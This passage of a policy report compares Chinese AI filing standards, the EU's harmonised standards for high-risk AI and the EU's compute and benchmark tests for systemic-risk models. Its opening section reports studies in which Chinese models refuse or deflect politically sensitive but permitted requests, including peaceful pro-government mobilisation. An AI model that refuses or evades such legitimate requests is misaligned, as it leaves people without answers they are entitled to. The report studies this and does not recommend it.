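Outside researchers have mostly studied what Chinese models refuse or leave out. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports experiments that changed only the country a request concerned. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. In a second experiment, requests to mobilise people drew more refusals even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. That fits the concern with "social mobilization" in Article 17, though the experiments cannot show whether the filing rules caused the pattern.

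The same researchers found that when the prompts were in Chinese, a larger share of the models' non-compliant responses deflected the question instead of openly refusing to answer. Neither the 2024 document nor the 2025 standard defines a refusal, so an assessor applying the 5% ceiling could count a change of subject as an answer. The strictest models were not the hardest to circumvent, so a high refusal rate on plainly worded questions is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined user.

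*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek's R1 model by using the company's API to request comments in Chinese on 646 politically sensitive topics. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Testing through the API measures the model together with any filter around it, whereas the standard's 90% pass mark applies to the model alone.

Some of the behaviour seems to come from the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the status of Taiwan and found both outright refusals and evasive answers. It also cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship-like behaviour persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output, which a filter on the company's servers would not explain.

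Models from other countries also avoid political subjects. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions across all the models, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience. China is unusual in having a national standard that sets numerical thresholds for how often models refuse.

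These studies don't show that a filed service has exceeded the 5% ceiling, because researchers choose politically sensitive questions, while a provider can fill its own question bank with easy ones about geography and festivals. The studies also provide little evidence about ordinary factual mistakes, which the standard itself barely measures.

### The case for a numerical rule

The drafters justify the standard by saying that generative AI has brought so many new risks that it is "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines". Developers might agree, because a small company cannot know when it has done enough to meet the Interim Measures' duty to take "effective measures", but it can plan and budget for a bank of 2,000 questions and a 90% score. Fixed numbers also make it harder for an official to demand 99% from one company and 85% from its rival.

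Another benefit of the standard is its ceiling on refusals. A provider that fears penalties has good reason to block every question about Chinese politics, and the ceiling makes such over-blocking a defect that an assessor can count. This depends on the test questions being chosen honestly. The ceiling also now appears only in the reference appendix, although the main text still requires models to answer everything that is not obviously extreme or a prompt for illegal content.

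Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the SAMR text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. A full assessment takes time, and the standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating it after every important update.

### Filing and enforcement up to late 2026

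Generative AI services file through a national procedure, while applications that call an already filed model register with local authorities. China had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) reports 1,245 and 955 by the end of October 2026. None of these figures counts separate models or companies.

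Phone makers now go through the procedure too. In July 2026 the CAC announced seven filed services for phones, including Apple Intelligence, which Apple's Shanghai subsidiary had filed on 8 July. On 29 September, AI filing numbers appeared in the Chinese regulatory records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports that services from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun joined the list that month.

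Penalties in 2025 centred on content safety and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A national campaign against the misuse of AI first targeted unfiled models and also examined how companies managed training data. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of AI companion apps, including Zhumengdao, over vulgar content from their virtual characters.

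The first phase of a 2026 campaign was larger. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. These totals suggest that providers take a real risk by staying outside the system. They are a poor measure of the quality of filed services, because they combine many kinds of violation and don't show how many models would fail a fresh test.

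The legal basis may also change. The filing duty still rests on measures that the government labelled interim in 2023. In July 2026, China's main economic planning agency called for faster work on a national AI law, and separate rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect.

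## The EU's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and relies on harmonised standards to explain how providers can meet them. It sets no pass mark, unlike China's standard, which sets one of 90% and lets the provider write the questions. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, gained legal recognition in October 2026, more than three years after the European Commission asked for the standards. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the other standards are still missing.

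### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before the Act became final, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that fits the adopted text. The Commission says it asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern high-risk systems, so the request does not cover general-purpose models.

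JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the Act and point out problems early, but they have no vote and write none of the text.

Once JTC 21 has a full draft, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body. The committee then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote formally on the final text. If they approve it, it becomes a European standard. Firms can then buy and follow the standard, but following it gives them no legal benefit under the Act yet.

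The Commission then decides whether the standard meets the requirements of the Act and the request. For AI, it plans to use its own staff and the Joint Research Centre instead of outside consultants, and about a dozen officials practised on the drafts in February 2025. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. The standard's Annex ZA shows what the presumption covers by matching clauses of the standard to articles of the Act.

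### What a provider gains by following a standard

Article 40 of the Act applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of its chapter on high-risk AI. These mostly concern the system itself, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 sets out the provider's duties as an organisation.

Under Article 43, standards can also affect who carries out the conformity assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has followed a standard. But the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state.

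AI inside a product already covered by EU safety law goes through that product's own assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows the harmonised standards for the product. Article 43, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, preserves this option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or their substitute for every requirement in Section 2. A manufacturer with no standard or substitute to apply for accuracy would therefore need a notified body, even if it had followed the standards for every other requirement.

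Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself as a substitute for harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also have no reason to expect that a suitable standard will be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but leave less freedom, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

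CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards, yet in February 2026 the European Commission had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to wait for the standards and perhaps issue guidance in the meantime, although guidance would not give a presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### EN 18286, the first standard to be cited

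The draft of EN 18286, on quality management, went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the standards seller iTeh Standards' listing, *prEN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. JTC 21 wrote a new text because the Commission had found that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, uses a different idea of risk.

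A quality management system is the set of procedures a firm uses to control its own work. Article 17 lists what a provider's system must contain, including test procedures, data management, risk management, incident reporting and a clear division of responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, and presents it as a way to conform to Article 17 in particular.

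The same announcement overstates the effect of EN 18286 in claiming that "This standard changes everything". If the manufacturer of the X-ray software follows it, the company will have a written procedure for testing each version and a named person who approves the release. But EN 18286 doesn't set a limit on how many collapsed lungs the software may miss, because accuracy needs a separate standard. Risk management, data, logging and human oversight also need their own standards.

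EN 18286 can cover a subject without giving a presumption of conformity on it, which is easy to miss. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, welcomes its measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for several of these. But a provider can have a fully documented procedure for managing risk while the remaining risks are still too high for Article 9, the Act's separate requirement on risk management. Providers therefore need to read Annex ZA before relying on the standard.

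EN 18286 may not create the presumption of conformity that its users expect. The standard chiefly serves Article 17, which is in Section 3, but Article 40(1) gives the presumption for Section 2. A copy of the June 2025 request shows that the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, a firm could follow EN 18286 fully and gain no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

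That reading would make the Commission's request and its citation of the standard largely pointless, so a court might well reject it. The Digital Omnibus also weighs against it, because a new passage in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help with the "presumption of conformity" for both Section 2 and Section 3. Legislators evidently thought the presumption could extend to Section 3, but they left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged. A cautious provider will keep evidence that its procedures satisfy Article 17 itself.

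EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist for standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources, but a quality management standard can hardly avoid setting requirements for the firm. The conflict comes from the Act, which regulates AI as a product but also sets requirements for how providers organise themselves.

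Small firms may not have to follow the full standard. The Act originally allowed only firms with fewer than ten employees to use a simplified form of quality management, but the European Union later extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Their procedures must still be rigorous enough to protect the people their AI systems affect.

### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

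Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change or something goes wrong. The X-ray software might find 90% of collapsed lungs in images from a hospital's main scanner but only 70% in images from the portable machine used in intensive care. The manufacturer must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, but the article sets no limit on such a drop.

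Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which their own biased outputs become training data. The security requirement covers attacks such as tampering with the training data or designing an image to cause the software to make errors. Under the Digital Omnibus, a system now counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, without the use of AI standards, if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

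No such route exists for accuracy, and a single required score would be hard to defend. For example, software might check X-rays from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a collapsed lung. On a sensitive setting, it finds 45 of the 50 but raises false alarms for 190 of the other 950. On a stricter setting, it finds only 35 but raises 19 false alarms. Overall accuracy is 80.5% on the sensitive setting and 96.6% on the stricter one. A rule requiring 95% accuracy would push the manufacturer towards the stricter setting, which misses 15 collapsed lungs instead of five.

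The better setting depends on how the hospital uses the software. False alarms do little harm if a radiologist reads every image anyway and the software only sets the order. They do much more if each one calls a surgical team out of bed. A standard written for every sector cannot specify one setting that suits all X-ray software, let alone one that also suits CV screening and exam marking.

The plans for the standard reflect this difficulty. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes an early version as providing "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular uses. This agrees with the Joint Research Centre's view that the standard should govern how providers choose and justify their metrics but need not name a score. The Commission will have to decide whether such a standard meets its own demand for tests that can show compliance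 objectively.

Standards for individual sectors could later set more specific numbers. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws. A joint standard for medical imaging, for example, could specify reference images and a minimum sensitivity for a narrow task. But the regulation's preamble states that joint standards should build on those already cited under each law, so most of them will have to wait for the general AI standards.

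### Where the other drafts stand

Public catalogues show how far the main drafts have progressed. The dates below for risk management and logging come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
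| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency; earlier, accuracy and robustness | 13 | Committee stage ended on 5 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | New project, 4 August 2026 |

Standards catalogues disagree about whether prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness or transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, gives the title as "Accuracy and robustness" and records the end of the committee stage in May. DIN uses the same title for a draft dated January 2027, but DIN's summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the title as "Transparency".

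JTC 21 has most likely split up a document that covered too much. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that the committee once planned for a single trustworthiness framework to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, half of the ten subjects in the request. Accuracy now has a separate Part 4, which DIN opened as a project only in August 2026. Some of the text probably already exists, so the standard may be less far behind than its late start date suggests.

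The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, 349 days after its public enquiry began. If that pace is a rough guide, the Commission would cite the logging standard in May 2027. The accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. Even then, providers would have no time to use it before the duties began. Later standards could move faster as the committee gains experience, but accuracy is a harder subject than quality management.

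### The attempt to speed up, and the postponement

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their delayed work. On 30 September their technical board postponed registering AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October the board asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish key drafts. It also allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without a formal vote.

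Skipping the vote means that comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a patients' group found a serious flaw in a draft, the flaw could remain in the first edition, which providers would have when the duties began. CEN and CENELEC defended the measure as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

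Despite these measures, the EU delayed the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. It postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray software, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Union justified the postponement on the grounds that the standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. Without these, each provider would have had to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and might have had to repeat the work once a standard appeared. Authorities in different countries could also have reached different conclusions about the same product. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not change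 them unless legislators amend the Act again.

The postponement delays protection for the people these systems assess, and some systems may escape the requirements for much longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole type and model. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards without a new certificate.

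A company could therefore sell a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2030 without having to meet the high-risk requirements. The later deadline gives companies 16 more months to qualify tools for the exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements, since a significant design change would make the tool subject to the full requirements.

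This exemption has limits. Software that never changes soon loses customers, and other laws, including those on discrimination and medical devices, still apply. The 2024 text of the Act also required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, whatever their age. How many companies will use the exemption depends largely on how authorities interpret a "significant" change, which matters more for software than for most products because developers update it so often.

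### Who decides what is acceptable

The committee has drawn attention because of the delay and the nature of its work. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, a standard on bias might set a limit on the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women.

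Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the inquiry, wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, with published affiliations and a balance of interests. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude the people the committee needs. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and an engineer from a company that sells high-risk AI has one. The Commission also thinks it reasonable for industry to have a central role, since companies are the main users of the standards.

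This is a good argument against excluding company experts but a weak one against naming their employers, since the committee could disclose those without losing any expertise. But CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers when they use information from outside the official minutes.

The Commission can cite real efforts to bring in other groups. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. EU grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the confederation, but this money must cover standards in every field, from toys to machinery. The small drafting groups of October 2025 may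 work against these efforts because they draw on experts who were already active, which favours organisations with staff to spare.

### The Court rulings and access to the text

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

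In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission then said that critics had quoted it incompletely, and accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the result. It had already changed its practice after the 2016 ruling, for instance by citing standards in the legislation part of the Official Journal instead of the notices part.

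The *Public.Resource.Org* case of 2024 established the public interest in disclosure. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. In a decision on medical-device standards that October, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling and noted that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on public access to documents.

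This principle has covered EN 18286 since its citation, even on the Commission's narrow reading of the ruling. But the standard is available on request rather than published for free, and iTeh Standards sells it as a download. A company can treat the price as a minor business expense, while a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether an employer's software provider followed the rules must either pay or file a request with the Commission and wait.

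CEN and CENELEC's internal rules keep working documents, including drafts and minutes, within the bodies that take part. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, they said they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than was customary for other standards. They cited a website, the inclusiveness newsletter (about 500 subscribers) and the public enquiry. However, the enquiry comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and a published draft does not show which options the experts rejected or who argued for them.

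In August 2025, the Commission refused Corporate Europe Observatory's request for minutes and affiliations, saying it did not hold the documents. But it later told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office and a few colleagues elsewhere can log in to the committee's folders, though the folders do not show who the experts work for. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

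In April 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. One possible means is the standardisation request, which already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part. The Commission could try to use its next request to make them publish minutes and affiliations as well, but the standards bodies are private organisations and may decline a request whose terms they dislike.

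## The EU's test for models with systemic risk: computing power or benchmarks

The EU's harmonised standards cover high-risk systems, while Article 51 of the AI Act sets out which general-purpose models need stricter rules. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities that bring systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The article also refers to "indicators and benchmarks" but names none. In 2025, three experts writing for the Joint Research Centre proposed to fill this gap with a single score that combines several benchmarks.

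### How the Act classifies a model

The Act's stricter rules apply to models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition becomes harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, so a model could meet it in 2023 and fall well short in 2026.

Article 51 of the AI Act gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the first group. The 10^25 threshold for training compute belongs to the first route and lets the Commission classify a model before anyone has tested it.

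For the second route, Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider. In the 2024 text, the list includes the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), the training data, the computation, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can therefore designate a model far below 10^25 FLOP. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that another study for the Joint Research Centre argues that even a less advanced model can harm society through wide use alone.

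A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that a model will cross it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines extend this duty to the planning stage, because companies reserve computing power for large training runs in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, one to three weeks before the main training begins, a developer usually knows that the model will cross the threshold.

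The developer can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Unlike the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, this presumption works against the developer. The developer has to argue about capabilities, but Article 51 does not say what benchmark score would be low enough to rebut the presumption.

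### Estimating the computation

A short formula gives the approximate computation before training starts:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

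Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A model of the same size would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A fuller calculation that allows for the length of its training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's result is only about 6% too low, as Erben and colleagues note.

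N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through a small part of the network. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP and would exceed the threshold.

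The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, training on that cluster would cross the EU threshold in about 18 days, and training on the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI completed in Memphis in July 2024 would take under three days.

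Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. They would still ask for both figures, since a large gap between them could point to a false report. But honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, which could determine whether a model near the threshold is counted as over it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use FLOP for two other decisions, one of which is whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

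Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

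Other governments have tended to set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a "frontier model". South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the figure to a decree, and the government's 2025 draft also proposed 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B therefore exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

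### What the estimate leaves out

Applying the formula only to the main training run leaves out the computation used in later training. Developers usually improve a model after the main run with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from those that earn a reward. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the computation for its R1 model to later training. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and later training made up 20% of the total, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the later training would have taken the model over the EU threshold.

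The Act's preamble counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out, because a developer can reuse it for many models and an auditor could hardly trace the computation behind it. For example, one company may keep every text its model generates, while another generates 100 and keeps the best one.

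Computation at the time of use does not count. A reasoning model can work through a hard question at length, or try several answers and choose one, which improves its performance without changing its parameters. Two companies could run identical models with different amounts of computation and get different abilities, but the training figure would be the same. Erben and colleagues accept that this weakens the link between training computation and capability, but they consider computation during use to be outside the scope of a rule for developers because it happens after release.

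Better data and more efficient methods also let developers build more capable models with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a variant of the H100. If those chips ran at 40% of the H100's speed, they would perform only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP even in four months, so V3 was probably below the EU threshold. Yet it outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which was far above the threshold, on all four benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre's trial of its alternative to the computing power test.

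### The capability index, step by step

That alternative comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The paper is expert advice and does not represent the Commission's position. The method has four steps.

First, the authority chooses a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, public, and cheap enough to run for about $1,000. None should be saturated, which the proposal defines as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. The suggested set has six benchmarks:

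- MMLU-Pro, with multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- GPQA-diamond, with science questions that can take an expert over half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, with short programming tasks
- 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, on building machine-learning systems

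Second, the authority collects the scores of many models under the same conditions. It then rescales the scores on each benchmark by subtracting their average and dividing by their typical spread, so that benchmarks with widely varying scores don't dominate the result.

Third, it applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that replaces several related measurements with a few combined ones. Models that do well on science questions also tend to do well on mathematics and code, so one weighted sum of their scores can preserve most of the differences between them. The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), in which three components explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark results.

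In the Joint Research Centre's trial, which used the first four benchmarks, the first component gave this formula:

index = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

Each score goes in as a fraction, so 73.5% becomes 0.735.

Fourth, the authority picks a reference model and uses its index as the threshold. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an index of 0.99, so a new model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its index were 0.99 or higher.

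To save money, a developer could stop testing a model early. In the example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that scored high enough would go on to the expensive software tasks.

### What the trial found

Hobbhahn and colleagues had results for 33 models. The table gives seven of them.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
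|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

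The index and the FLOP threshold can classify the same model differently. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold but scores below GPT-4o on the index, while DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold but scores above GPT-4o. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the index gives the more sensible result for this pair.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. Nine of the 33 models reach a threshold set at GPT-4o, but only two would reach one set at o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice arbitrary and write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. No calculation can determine how close to the frontier a model must be before the stricter duties make sense.

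The first component explained 69% of the variation between models, and the next two explained 18% and 6%. An index based on the first component alone therefore discards nearly a third of the variation. The four benchmarks received almost equal weights, from 23% to 26% of the total, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. The proposal includes a similar simplified version, which a court or a small developer could follow more easily.

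Some of the data are clearly wrong. Hobbhahn and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, has a mathematics score of 73.3%, far above GPT-4o's 47.6%, which is hard to believe because Llama 2 7B scored only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The study presents the trial as a proof of concept, but in practice a faulty test setup could exempt a powerful model from the rules on systemic risk.

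To check the method's stability, Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.93. At 0.91, about 23 of the 528 pairs of models switch order.

That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but the legal result depends on the few models near the line. Suppose random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points affects each of a model's four scores, the smallest disturbance in the study. The resulting error in the index is:

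0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

The gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o is only 0.05. With errors of that size, Mistral Large would reach the threshold about one time in three. Averaging several runs, as the proposal recommends for most of the question tests, would make this less likely.

The *ADELE technical blog* raises a more basic objection, that results from this kind of analysis change with the models and benchmarks included. It also argues that claiming language models have only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with how uneven their abilities are. A model might be mediocre at mathematics and excellent at finding security flaws, and an average would hide the ability that worries regulators most. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they warn that the index is only as general as its benchmarks.

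### How quickly the benchmarks decay

Several of the proposed benchmarks were already near the end of their useful life. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated leading models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro would soon follow. Yet the top HumanEval scores in their trial were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the benchmark did not count as saturated under their one-point test. That test is too lenient if the answer key contains errors, because a model that answers correctly then cannot score close to 100%. The proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum score in such cases, provided someone has found the errors.

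Finding errors can take a long time, even in carefully written tests. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The update included a corrected version of the top tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. If the three best models each missed one problem, their scores would be tied, but the benchmark would still not count as saturated under the one-point test.

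SWE-bench Verified is one of the six suggested benchmarks. In February 2026, four months after the Joint Research Centre published the study, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A representative sample of 50 would contain about eight of these flawed problems.

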